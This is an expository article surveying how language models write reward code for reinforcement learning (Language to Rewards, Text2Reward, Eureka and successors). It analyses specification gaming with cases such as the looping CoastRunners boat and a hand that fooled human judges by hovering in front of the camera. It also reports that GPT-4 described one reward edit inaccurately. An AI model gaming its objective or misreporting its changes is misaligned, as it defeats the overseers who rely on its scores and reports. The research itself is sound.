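# Reward functions written as readable code by language models

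## What a reward function is and how it gets gamed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever produces higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers have usually written it by hand, as a few lines of code, or trained a neural network to supply it. Since 2023, several research groups have had language models such as GPT-4 write it instead. The model reads a description of the task and returns a short program that a person can read. In each case, the agent learns from the rule as it stands, even where the rule fails to capture what its author intended.

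### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a small test task from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds that researchers use to compare training methods. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach a green square. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is locked. The agent sees only a patch of seven by seven squares, and at each step it picks one of seven *actions*: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which works the door) and "done". Drop and "done" have no use in this task. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent sees into a choice of action. An episode ends when the agent reaches the green square or runs out of steps. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so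 an agent that uses half its allowed steps receives 0.55. The reward for failure is 0.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, define it as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, delaying a reward of 1 by fifty steps cuts its contribution to about 0.6.

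A reward that arrives only at the end, like this one, is *sparse*. An untrained agent moves mostly at random, so it rarely fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the square in that order. Nearly every episode ends with a reward of 0, which gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on an 8×8 DoorKey grid for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a standard training algorithm, using ten random seeds. With the sparse reward alone, the agents succeeded in 2.3% of their last 100 episodes. When the researchers added bonuses for intermediate steps, which a person had written and tuned, the agents succeeded in 100%.

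Adding such bonuses is called *reward shaping*. It makes the reward *dense*, meaning that the agent gets feedback along the way. Shaping does not always help. In FourRooms, another MiniGrid task, agents reached 27.2% without shaping and only 17.7% with the hand-written bonuses. Shaping can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, except in a restricted form known as potential-based shaping. Yang and colleagues treat shaping and gaming as parts of the same problem, since each added term gives the policy something else to exploit.

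Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, used the same key-and-door task to argue for writing rewards as programs, before language models took over the writing. In their method an engineer writes the structure (which events matter and how they relate) and leaves the amounts blank. An algorithm then fills in the blanks from recordings of an expert doing the task. A much simplified program in that spirit, with amounts chosen here for illustration, might read:

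```
def reward(event):
    if event == "reach_goal":   return  1.0
    if event == "unlock_door":  return  0.3
    if event == "pick_up_key":  return  0.2
    if event == "drop_key":     return -0.1
    return 0.0
```

This reward function is easy to follow, but it has a loophole. An agent that repeatedly picks up the key and drops it gains 0.1 every two steps. Over a hundred steps this yields 5 points, or about 3.2 after discounting at 0.99, while the intended route yields at most 1.5 and then ends the episode. Zhou and Li warn of this loop, which occurs whenever the penalty for dropping the key is smaller than the bonus for picking it up. One of their constraints, that no event may give a larger reward than reaching the goal, would not prevent the loop, because small rewards add up. Another constraint penalises dropping an unused key, and the penalty must be large enough to cancel the bonus.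 Penalties can also cause problems if they are too large. If closing the door is penalised too heavily, a half-trained agent may learn to avoid the door permanently.

### The reward design problem

A designer needs some way to tell whether a reward function is any good. The reward itself cannot serve, since the key-dropping agent would pass with top marks. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, pulled the two apart. Their model was evolution, which favours animals that reproduce, although the animals learn from things like hunger and curiosity. An agent A lives in an environment E, drawn from a distribution P, and learns there from a reward function r. Its life leaves a history h, and a separate fitness function F gives that history a score. The best reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

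r* = arg maxᵣ 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Rewarding the agent with F itself can never beat r*, because F is among the candidates. r* can do better than F because a real agent has limited time and learns imperfectly. Singh and colleagues built a 6×6 grid with two boxes that could hold food, counted each meal as one unit of fitness, and tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes over going hungry beside closed ones, so by the time food appeared, the agent already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. It ate more than an agent with the best reward based on eating alone. Under some other candidates, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because the bonus meant to lead them to food drew them away from eating.

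*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the definition to code, using GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. The problem is defined by a world model M, a learning algorithm 𝒜 that turns any reward function R into a trained policy, and a task metric F that scores the policy. Given a sentence describing the task, the system has to output a program R that makes F(𝒜(R)) as high as possible. Singh and colleagues' F covers a whole lifetime, including the mistakes of early learning, and averages over many environments, whereas *Eureka*'s F scores the trained policy in one environment. The system can get a score from F only by running a policy.

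The formula includes the learning algorithm, which matters when judging a reward function by reading it. As Ma and colleagues point out, the same R can work well with one algorithm or choice of settings and badly with another. In practice, designers find rewards by trial and error; 92% of the practitioners whom Booth and colleagues polled in 2023 said they worked this way.

### Specification gaming

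Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (*Specification gaming*, 2020). Many researchers call it reward hacking. Krakovna and her colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, and the best known comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei.

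OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's own score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The team assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored 20% higher on average than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

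The rule "points for hitting targets" is easy to read, but the trouble came from where the targets stood and how they came back, which the rule doesn't mention. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues' collection, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. Here a careful reader could have caught the problem from the rule alone, since the reward did not require the blue block.

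Krakovna and colleagues warn that a reward function that looks sound now may fail as learning algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one missed.

### Four outcomes to count apart

Bad reward code does not always lead to gaming. It can go wrong in four ways, which leave different traces in the reward and in the task metric:

| Outcome | Reward earned | Task metric |
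|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | none | none |
| The reward teaches nothing | low | low |
| The agent collects the reward without doing the task | high | low |
| The agent does the task in an unsafe or unwanted way | high | high |

Code that does not run wastes the least compute of any failure, because the error shows up before training starts. GPT-4's first attempt at a reward program sometimes crashes, so Ma and colleagues generated 16 programs at a time. In every environment they considered, at least one of the first 16 ran. Wang and colleagues test each program on dummy inputs and send errors back to the model for up to three retries. Some programs pass such a test but still represent the environment incorrectly, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Where these programs belong in the table depends on the results of training with them.

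An agent learns nothing from a reward whose bonuses are too small or too rare to steer it. DoorKey's original reward is correct but nearly has this problem. Wang and colleagues flag possible cases when the success rate and average reward are both below 0.1 after a short trial run.

The boat race belongs in the third row, and so does a program that Wang and colleagues' language model wrote for DoorKey. The program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles, accumulating reward but reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. Their automatic check looks for this pattern, defined as an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. They call the check a heuristic rather than proof of reward hacking, which is fair, because an agent that has learned to fetch the key but not yet how to use it could produce the same numbers.

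The problem in the last row is the hardest to see because every number looks fine. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to train a simulated humanoid to run, then trained another while a person typed comments on its gait between rounds of reward writing. They showed videos of both to 20 people from outside the project. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which had a safer and steadier gait but ran a bit slower, so it would have ranked lower on speed alone.

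Grouping these together makes any estimate of how common gaming is unreliable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, likewise argues that reward hacking covers several distinct mechanisms that should not be combined into one rate. A study of reward code that reports only the success rate counts the first three rows as failures, without separating gaming from crashes and weak bonuses, and counts the fourth row as a success.

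### Rewards that nobody can read

When researchers can't write down what they want, they often train a reward model. People compare pairs of behaviours and mark the one they prefer, and a neural network learns to score the preferred kind higher. Agents also game reward models. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the human judges think it had succeeded.

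With the Lego reward, an engineer can afterwards find the line about the bottom face and rewrite it, but a neural network has no such line. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, finds that researchers treat most of them as black boxes that give scores or critiques without explanations a person could check. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight the inputs that most affect a network's output. It found that learned rewards often relied on accidental features of the environment, but also that the saliency methods often drew attention to irrelevant changes in the reward.

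A learned reward can still be readable. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns rewards from the same kind of human comparisons but stores each one as a tree of simple rules, which people can print out and use for debugging. The paper's experiments give evidence that this works even in complex continuous environments.

Language models can also score behaviour directly, without writing a program. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of a task, a user's wishes and a text account of what the agent had just done, and asked whether the behaviour satisfied the user. They converted the answer to a 1 or a 0 and used it as the reward. In one experiment, the agent played a bargaining game for a user with a preference such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the money. A single example with a short explanation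 was enough for GPT-3 to label offers accurately; without the explanation, accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average.

This is a convenient way to ask for something as vague as a "versatile" negotiator, which Kwon and colleagues also tried. But a person can read only the request, not the threshold that GPT-3 applied to the offers, and would have to test many offers to find it. A reward program states the threshold in code, where a person can change it and then retrain only the agent. Ma and colleagues emphasize this contrast and call Eureka's output "white-box reward code".

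As the boat race showed, people can read a rule without foreseeing what an agent will do with it. Does readable reward code make gaming easier to find and fix? How often do agents game the rewards that language models write?

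## From an instruction to reward code: Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

Language to Rewards and Text2Reward, both from 2023, use GPT-4 to turn an instruction such as "open the drawer" into reward code for a robot. In Language to Rewards, engineers write a set of reward terms in advance, and GPT-4 chooses among them and sets their parameters, so a person checking the result has only a few settings to read. Text2Reward has GPT-4 write the whole function, which means the person has to read an unfamiliar program.

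### Language to Rewards

Language models can describe how a dog would look standing on its hind legs, but their training data contains little about how much force a particular robot's hip motor should apply. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to set the targets in a reward function and an optimiser to work out the movements that reach them.

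The reward always has the same form, a weighted sum of penalties:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ, called a residual, measures how far some quantity is from its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty, which is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is its weight. For example, if the robot's body should be at height ψ and is at height h, the residual is h − ψ. The team wrote five residuals for a robot arm with a jointed hand and eleven for a four-legged robot, covering the position, tilt and speed of its body and the position of its feet.

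GPT-4 does the translation in two steps, each with its own prompt. The first prompt contains a template that describes movement in plain English, with blanks for numbers and choices. GPT-4 fills in the blanks and drops optional lines the task does not need. The second prompt lists the functions that set the targets, gives one example of the format, and tells GPT-4 not to invent new functions.

For the instruction "Make robot dog stand up on two feet", the first step gives a description in which the body pitches up by 90 degrees, its centre is 0.7 metres high, and both front feet are 0.7 metres off the ground. The second step gives the code below, with comments added:

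```
set_torso_rewards(height=0.7, pitch=np.deg2rad(90))  # body upright
set_feet_pos_rewards('front_left', height=0.7)       # paw in the air
set_feet_pos_rewards('back_left', height=0.0)        # paw on the ground
set_feet_pos_rewards('front_right', height=0.7)      # paw in the air
set_feet_pos_rewards('back_right', height=0.0)       # paw on the ground
```

Yu and colleagues passed this reward to a planner, MuJoCo MPC, instead of training a policy on it. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, carries out the first action and then plans again. A person can watch the simulated robot in real time and type a correction. Planning, like training, risks gaming the reward, because both search for whatever raises it.

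Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot (such as rolling over) and eight for the arm (such as turning on a faucet). They had GPT-4 write ten programs per task and ran each one 50 times. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline called Code as Policies, in which GPT-4 writes code that calls ready-made skills such as walking or closing the hand.

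Language to Rewards also tested the second prompt without the first, and this version often left out a step. When asked to open a drawer, GPT-4 would reward an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. Two sample programs for the faucet task have the same gap, with a single reward line that sets the faucet's target to fully open. The reward doesn't guide the hand to the faucet, so the hand has to reach it by chance. Since nothing in the code is wrong, a reader would have to think through the task to notice the missing step. Another sample from this version, for standing on two feet, sets the body's pitch to 0 instead of 90 degrees. That mistake is much easier to catch because the number contradicts the instruction.

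Corrections can be just as easy to check. Yu and colleagues asked the standing robot dog to moonwalk, and GPT-4 wrote a reward for moving the body backward and swinging the feet backward. The user explained that the feet should swing as if walking forward, and asked for a speed of 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 changed the body's target speed from −0.2 to −0.5 and the swing of the feet from −0.2 to 0.2.

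The simulated robot's moonwalk depended on unrealistically powerful motors, a flaw that was not visible in the reward code. The team explained in the README of their code repository, *language to reward 2023* (2023), that the moonwalk came from an older robot model and that the released model cannot do it. A similar problem came up when they moved to a real arm. The planner sometimes found fast, agile movements that worked in simulation but were beyond current hardware, so the team added a reward term that penalises high speeds. With that term, the real arm picked up an apple and a Rubik's cube in 7 of 10 attempts each and opened a drawer in 8 of 10.

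The fixed terms also limit the behavior GPT-4 can specify. Engineers have to write a new template for each type of robot body, and a motion like walking gracefully is hard to describe in words, let alone numbers. The reward also can't change partway through a task. To get an apple into a drawer, a user had to give four instructions in order, each producing a new reward: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go, and close the drawer. Yu and colleagues accept this trade-off because limiting the possible rewards makes the system more stable, though less flexible.

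### Text2Reward

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, dropped the fixed terms and let GPT-4 write any Python function that returns a number for each step. To do that, GPT-4 needs to know what the simulator can measure. Experts describe the simulator as a short set of Python classes, roughly like this:

```
class BaseEnv:
    cubeA, cubeB : RigidObject
    robot : PandaRobot
class PandaRobot:
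    ee_pose : ObjectPose        # where the gripper is and how it is turned
    gripper_openness : float    # from 0 to 1
    check_grasp(obj) -> bool    # is the gripper holding obj?
```

The prompt for these robot-arm tasks also lists the usual components of a reward: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, and a penalty for large actions. It suggests splitting the reward into stages with if-else statements, so that the robot is rewarded for different things before and after it grasps an object.

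GPT-4 gets nothing more in the *zero-shot* version, but in the *few-shot* version it also gets one worked example. The system keeps a library of instructions paired with reward programs known to work, and retrieves the pair whose instruction is most similar to the new task, excluding the experts' own program for that task. Text2Reward therefore needs access to the task's source code and a stock of good reward programs, as *DrS* (2024), a paper on learning rewards from success signals, points out.

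GPT-4 seems to borrow heavily from the example. For Pick Cube, in which the robot moves a cube to a target position, the experts' program gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, while GPT-4's few-shot program gives 2.25 and 0.25. GPT-4 probably copied these amounts from the experts' program for a related task, Lift Cube, which uses exactly the same ones. Xie and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a sign that language models can tune such amounts.

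Before training, the system runs each program and sends any error message back to GPT-4 until the code works. To see what goes wrong without this step, Xie and colleagues went through 100 zero-shot and 100 few-shot programs by hand:

| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an attribute that belongs to another class | 6% | 4% |
| Uses an attribute that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
| Has a syntax error or mismatched array shapes | 3% | 3% |
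| Imports the wrong package | 1% | 1% |
| Runs without error | 87% | 90% |

Sending errors back to the language model reduced the failure rate from about 10% to nearly zero. A program that runs but rewards the wrong behaviour counts as correct in this analysis.

Xie and colleagues then trained policies on the rewards, which took between half an hour and ten hours per task. They used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and presented the results in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, GPT-4's programs led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those from the benchmarks' expert-written reward functions. The team chose training settings that suited the experts' rewards, which if anything put GPT-4's at a disadvantage. But ten of the tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark published in 2020, so GPT-4's training data may have included the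 benchmark's reward code.

Text2Reward also taught two simulated robots, one with a single leg and one with four, six movements such as a backflip and lying down. The authors had no expert rewards to compare against, so they watched 100 attempts at each movement and judged 94% to 100% of them successful. Policies trained in simulation also picked up and stacked cubes with a real robot arm.

### What the template gives up

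Xie and colleagues adapted the Language to Rewards prompt to their own setup and found that it worked on only two tasks from ManiSkill2, the other robot-arm benchmark, partly because its terms treat each object as a single point, which describes a chair poorly. To test the effect of the template's form on its own, they removed every if-else statement from the experts' programs and added up the remaining terms. Agents trained on these sums failed on three harder tasks, but on three simple tasks they did about as well as agents trained on zero-shot programs.

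This is good evidence that stages matter when an agent learns by trial and error. It is weaker evidence about Language to Rewards as Yu and colleagues built it, because their system uses a planner instead of training. Ma and colleagues also used trained policies when they compared Eureka with Language to Rewards.

The task of opening a cabinet door shows why simply adding up reward terms can be inadequate. The experts' program rewards moving the door until it is open, and only then rewards keeping it still. GPT-4's zero-shot program has no such stages and gives 1 point for every step in which the door is still. An agent could collect this bonus from the first step by doing nothing, because an untouched door is already still.

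A careful reader would question the bonus for stillness, but Xie and colleagues report that zero-shot programs did better than few-shot ones on this task. Another term gives more reward the further the door opens, which may have outweighed that bonus.

### Revising a reward after watching the robot

In Text2Reward, a person can watch a video of the trained robot and comment on it, and GPT-4 then rewrites the reward. Xie and colleagues give the full record for one task, Stack Cube, in which the robot must place cube A on cube B and let go.

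The first program gives 5 points per step if cube A rests on cube B and the gripper has let go. Otherwise the robot can earn up to 3 points per step: nearly 1 for being close to cube A, 1 for holding it, and nearly 1 for holding it in the right place. After training, the robot stacked the cube but held on to it.

A likely reason is that the program lowers the reward when the robot lets go of the cube. A robot holding the cube in place already gets about 3 points per step. After it lets go, the reward falls to about 1 until the cube comes to rest, then rises to 5. An agent that has rarely released the cube cleanly may never learn that the drop is temporary. Letting go may also not be worthwhile at all. If the simulator ends the episode on success, the agent receives the 5 only once, and a long run of 3s is worth more. The program doesn't show whether the simulator does this.

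The person giving feedback wrote that the robot should release cube A after stacking it. GPT-4 changed the program in two places, shown here in shortened form:

```
if on_target and static:
    reward += 5
    if not grasped:
        reward += 5
...
if grasped:
    reward += place_reward
    if on_target:
        reward += 3 if not grasped else -3
```

With the first change, letting go of a stacked cube earns 10 points per step, while holding it there earns about 5. The second change is meant to add 3 points for letting go and subtract 3 for holding on. But it was mistakenly placed inside a block that runs only when the robot is holding the cube, so the robot can get the penalty but never the bonus.

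The penalty still pushes the robot towards letting go, but it now also discourages moving the cube into the target zone. Holding the cube just outside the zone earns about 2.9 points per step, while moving it inside drops the reward to about 0 until the cube stops moving. This may be part of why the retrained robot succeeded only some of the time.

The person then asked for a denser reward that would make the robot succeed more reliably. GPT-4 added several terms, including another bonus for an open gripper that again applies only while the robot is holding the cube. Even so, such feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first program came from a few-shot prompt. Programs that started from a zero-shot prompt improved less. The experiment covered only three starting programs per prompt type.

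Feedback also helped when the instruction was vague. When told to "lie down", the four-legged robot learned to do so, but not in the orientation the user wanted. The user then said which way up it should be, and GPT-4 wrote a reward that produced the right pose.

### What a reader has to check

With Language to Rewards, an engineer can check the reward terms once and rely on them for every later task. For each task, a reader then needs to check whether GPT-4 chose the right terms, set sensible numbers and left anything out. Someone who doesn't program can do most of this from the plain-English description. Omissions are the hardest to notice, as with the faucet.

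Text2Reward gives a reader much more to check, and the reader has to start over with each program. A reader can spot the stacking mistake only by looking at the block of code around the faulty line. The few-shot program for pushing a chair is more than 40 lines long and computes two values it never uses.

Comments in the code can mislead too. In the program for a backflip, GPT-4 commented that rotation around the foot joint means a flip is happening. But the code rewards the speed of that joint in either direction, so swinging the foot back and forth would also earn reward. The robot learned to flip anyway, and the authors judged all 100 attempts successful.

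Xie and colleagues describe their reward code as highly interpretable, and give this as a reason for choosing code over a neural network. They used the code to explain some of their own results, such as slow learning on the cabinet door, which they traced to a few-shot program that left out a term. But they did not test whether other people could find or fix a flaw by reading the code. The people who gave feedback were the authors themselves, and they saw only a video of the robot and a graph of its success during training. They hid the code on purpose, to show that users who can't program could still help. The gains from feedback are therefore evidence that people can help by watching the robot, but they don't show whether reading the code helps.

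Yu and colleagues claim only that reward terms are modular and that this lets users steer the robot. They don't present the code as a way to catch mistakes, and they didn't test it as one. Later studies have shown reward functions to readers. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call programs like these relatively interpretable and easy to modify. They add that if the available variables leave out something important about the task, a program can run exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour.

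## Eureka and later systems that search over reward programs

In Text2Reward, a person watched the trained robot and told GPT-4 what to change. Eureka automates this step. It trains policies on many reward programs, scores the policies with the task metric, and sends GPT-4 the best program with a log of the policy's training. The search can run without anyone reading the code or watching the robot, in which case the task metric alone determines which program counts as best.

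### How the search works

Ma and colleagues give GPT-4 a description of the task and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the code that computes what the agent observes, such as positions and speeds, and leaves out any existing reward. The prompt contains no worked examples and no ready-made terms, only general advice on writing rewards. It also requires each program to return its components by name along with the total. The search then repeats five steps:

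1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
2. The system trains a policy with PPO on every program that runs.
3. The task metric scores each policy, and the system picks the program with the highest score.
4. The system summarises that program's training as text. The summary lists the value of every reward component and of the task metric at regular intervals, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each.
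5. GPT-4 receives the program and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues call the summary *reward reflection*. The task metric can show that a policy failed, but not which reward component caused the failure. The prompt therefore gives GPT-4 three rules for reading the component values. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changes during training, the agent can't improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should shrink it.

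After five rounds, the search returns the best program found in any round. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, so they chose the final program from up to 400 candidates. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

### One program, line by line

The paper's main illustration is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. After several edits, GPT-4's program looks roughly like this (simplified, with comments added):

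```
rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2   # 0 at the goal, at most 1
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)                      # 1 at the goal, soon near 0
gap      = distance(nearest_fingertip, object)
closeness = clamp(exp(-10 * gap), 0, 1)             # higher when a finger is near
spin     = norm(object_angvel)                      # how fast the object turns
penalty  = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
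total    = 0.5*rotation + 0.3*closeness - 0.2*penalty
```

The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion. The first line multiplies the object's quaternion by the goal's, term by term, and adds the products, which gives 1 when the two are identical. The second line turns the difference into a reward that falls off steeply, so an object about 74 degrees from its target earns only 0.05. An earlier version used 20 instead of 30, so its reward fell off less steeply.

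A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but the program doesn't account for this. If the object's quaternion is the negative of the goal's, the sum is −1 and `rot_diff` is 1, so the object gets almost no reward for matching the goal orientation exactly.

The closeness term is meant to reward the hand for keeping a finger near the object. Its first version added the distance to the reward, so the reward grew as the finger moved away, but a later edit fixed this.

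The penalty for spinning is also backwards, because it shrinks as the object spins faster. It is nearly 0.2 points per step just above the threshold of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at 1.5. Ma and colleagues don't comment on this, although the same mistake appears in another program they print for the same task. There, GPT-4 introduced the term as "a penalty for large angular velocities", and the task metric rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes. Each score came from a single training run, so the gain could be chance.

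### An edit prompted by component values

The paper also shows GPT-4 revising an expert's reward for a task in which one robot hand passes an object to another. According to the training summary, the distance between the object and its goal fell from 0.41 to 0.21, but the error in the object's orientation stayed at about 2.2 radians.

GPT-4 concluded, following the rules in its prompt, that training could not improve the orientation component. It said that it would make the reward more sensitive to orientation and leave the distance component as it was. With d for the distance and r for the orientation error, the two rewards are:

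Expert: exp(−10d − 0.2r)

GPT-4: exp(−12.5d − 0.1r)

The edit halved the weight on orientation and raised the weight on distance by a quarter, so it made neither of the changes GPT-4 had announced. This is hard to see in the code because GPT-4 split one exponential into a product of two, so a reader has to multiply out the constants to compare the weights.

The success rate nonetheless rose from 33% to 64%. The task metric counts a pass as successful when the object is within 0.03 of its goal position, whatever its orientation. A reward that gives less weight to orientation may therefore score better.

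### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. Nine of the tasks, such as running or balancing a ball, came with the simulator Isaac Gym. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands work together on tasks such as opening a bottle. The expert rewards were those written by the researchers who built the tasks. Both benchmarks appeared around or after GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021, so GPT-4 is less likely to have memorised their rewards than those of Meta-World, which Text2Reward used.

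Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, which is how often the paper says Eureka "outperforms" the experts, so the paper's figure seems to include ties.

The paper also reports an average normalised improvement of 52%. Its score for each task is

(Eureka − sparse) ÷ |expert − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. The expert reward thus scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few tasks gave extreme values. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the expert reward there must have been within about 8 percentage points of the sparse one.

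The training settings favoured the experts, because the benchmark's developers had tuned them to suit the expert rewards. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of programs using the same metric that was later used to evaluate the winner. The experts had presumably revised their rewards by trial and error too, but on a far smaller scale.

When Ma and colleagues removed the component values from the summary and left only the task metric, the normalised score fell by 28.6% on average across the Isaac tasks, and by more on robots with more moving parts. This is good evidence that splitting a reward into named components makes it easier to improve, at least when GPT-4 is reading the values. Two rounds of 16 programs also beat one round of 32, so revising programs worked better than sampling more first attempts.

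Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but far worse on complex ones. Ma and colleagues had written new templates for Language to Rewards, reusing terms from the expert rewards where they could. In one task, a humanoid had to run as fast as possible, but the template only allowed a target speed. The language model set this to 3.6, so running any faster would have lowered the reward. The resulting policy did no better than one trained on the sparse reward.

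Ma and colleagues also started Eureka from an expert's reward. On every task they tried, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. On a kettle-pouring task, success rose from 11% to 91%. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

### Winning rewards that differ from the experts'

Many of the Isaac tasks are versions of well-known problems, so GPT-4 might have just reworded familiar rewards. To check, Ma and colleagues calculated both the Eureka reward and the expert reward for every step of training with a Eureka reward, then computed the correlation between the two. Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's while outperforming it, and a few correlated negatively. Correlations were lower on harder tasks.

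Ma and colleagues think expert rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different and better ones. They say the negative cases may reveal new design principles that run counter to human intuition, but the two examples they print suggest more ordinary explanations.

One reward program, for opening a cabinet, adds exp(20 × opening) to two other terms that never exceed 1. At an opening of 0.39, where the task counts as done, the exponential term is about 2,400. The correlation coefficient used to compare rewards measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and a few enormous values can dominate it, so two rewards could agree on which behaviour is better and still correlate weakly.

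The other example is for turning an object in the hand, and contains a mistake that happens to work. The program multiplies the two quaternions as before to get a number x. It then takes the smaller of x and 1 − x and treats the result as a distance to the goal. A comment claims that this keeps the number between 0 and 1, but it can go as low as −1. The rotation term comes out as follows:

| Object's orientation | x | Rotation term |
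|---|---|---|
| At the goal, same sign | 1 | 1.00 |
| Half a turn away | 0 | 1.00 |
| At the goal, opposite sign | −1 | 1.65 |

The term is highest at the goal only when the quaternions have opposite signs. When they have the same sign, the right orientation earns no more than one that is half a turn off. A careful reviewer might well have rejected the program, but it scored 1.45, against 1 for the expert's.

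These cases complicate the argument for readable rewards. People can find real errors by reading the code, but some of those errors do little harm, and a good reward may look nothing like the one an expert would write.

### The task metric as a second target

If an agent games its reward program, it will score low on the task metric and the search will drop that program. The same selection also protects against unclear instructions. GPT-4 received, word for word, the official description of the DoorCloseInward task, which says that "a closed door" has "to be opened". The search would drop a program based on the wrong reading because it would score badly.

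This protection depends on the quality of the task metric. The search keeps whichever program raises the metric most, so a flaw in the metric can end up in the reward code. In the PushBlock task, two hands must push two blocks to separate goals. The metric gives 1 point if both blocks arrive, half a point if only the left one does, and nothing if only the right one does. Suppose one reward program trains the hands to reliably get the left block to its goal and ignore the right one. A second program trains them to get both blocks there 40% of the time and only the right one otherwise. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the search would build on the first, even though it never completes the task.

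Ma and colleagues print one of Eureka's programs for PushBlock beside the expert's, which is full of commented-out lines, to show that Eureka's is cleaner and easier to inspect. Eureka's program is easy to read, but it contains only one block position, which it compares with both goals, so it doesn't reward moving a second block. Moving a single block can earn at most half the available score. They don't mention that the second block is missing.

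Some metrics leave out things that people care about. For the running humanoid, the metric is forward speed. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a person's typed comments, the first policy moved in squat jumps, and a later one hopped on one foot. Speed alone would not rule out either gait. Ma and colleagues list the need for a task metric as a limitation and propose human feedback for goals that are hard to express as a formula.

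### What later systems change

In *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), training a policy to test one reward program on a two-handed task took between 23 minutes and more than two hours on average, depending on the task. Much of the work since Eureka has tried to find better reward programs with less training.

**Populations and preferences.** Eureka revises only the best program from the previous round, even if an earlier one was better. REvolve, from 2025, keeps a population of programs. It picks high-scoring ones as parents, and a language model either modifies one or combines two. In its original version, people's ratings of the agents' behaviour replace a formula. Agents can also game human judgement, as in the case of the hand that only seemed to grasp its object. R*, also from 2025, alternates between changing a program's structure and tuning its numbers. Li and colleagues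 had to reimplement it because no code had been released. In their version, five language-model critics supply the preferences that guide the tuning.

RF-Agent uses tree search, with each revised reward program branching from the one it was based on. To choose which program to revise next, it uses a rule from game-playing software that balances high-scoring branches against rarely tried ones. A language model then revises the chosen program in one of five set ways.

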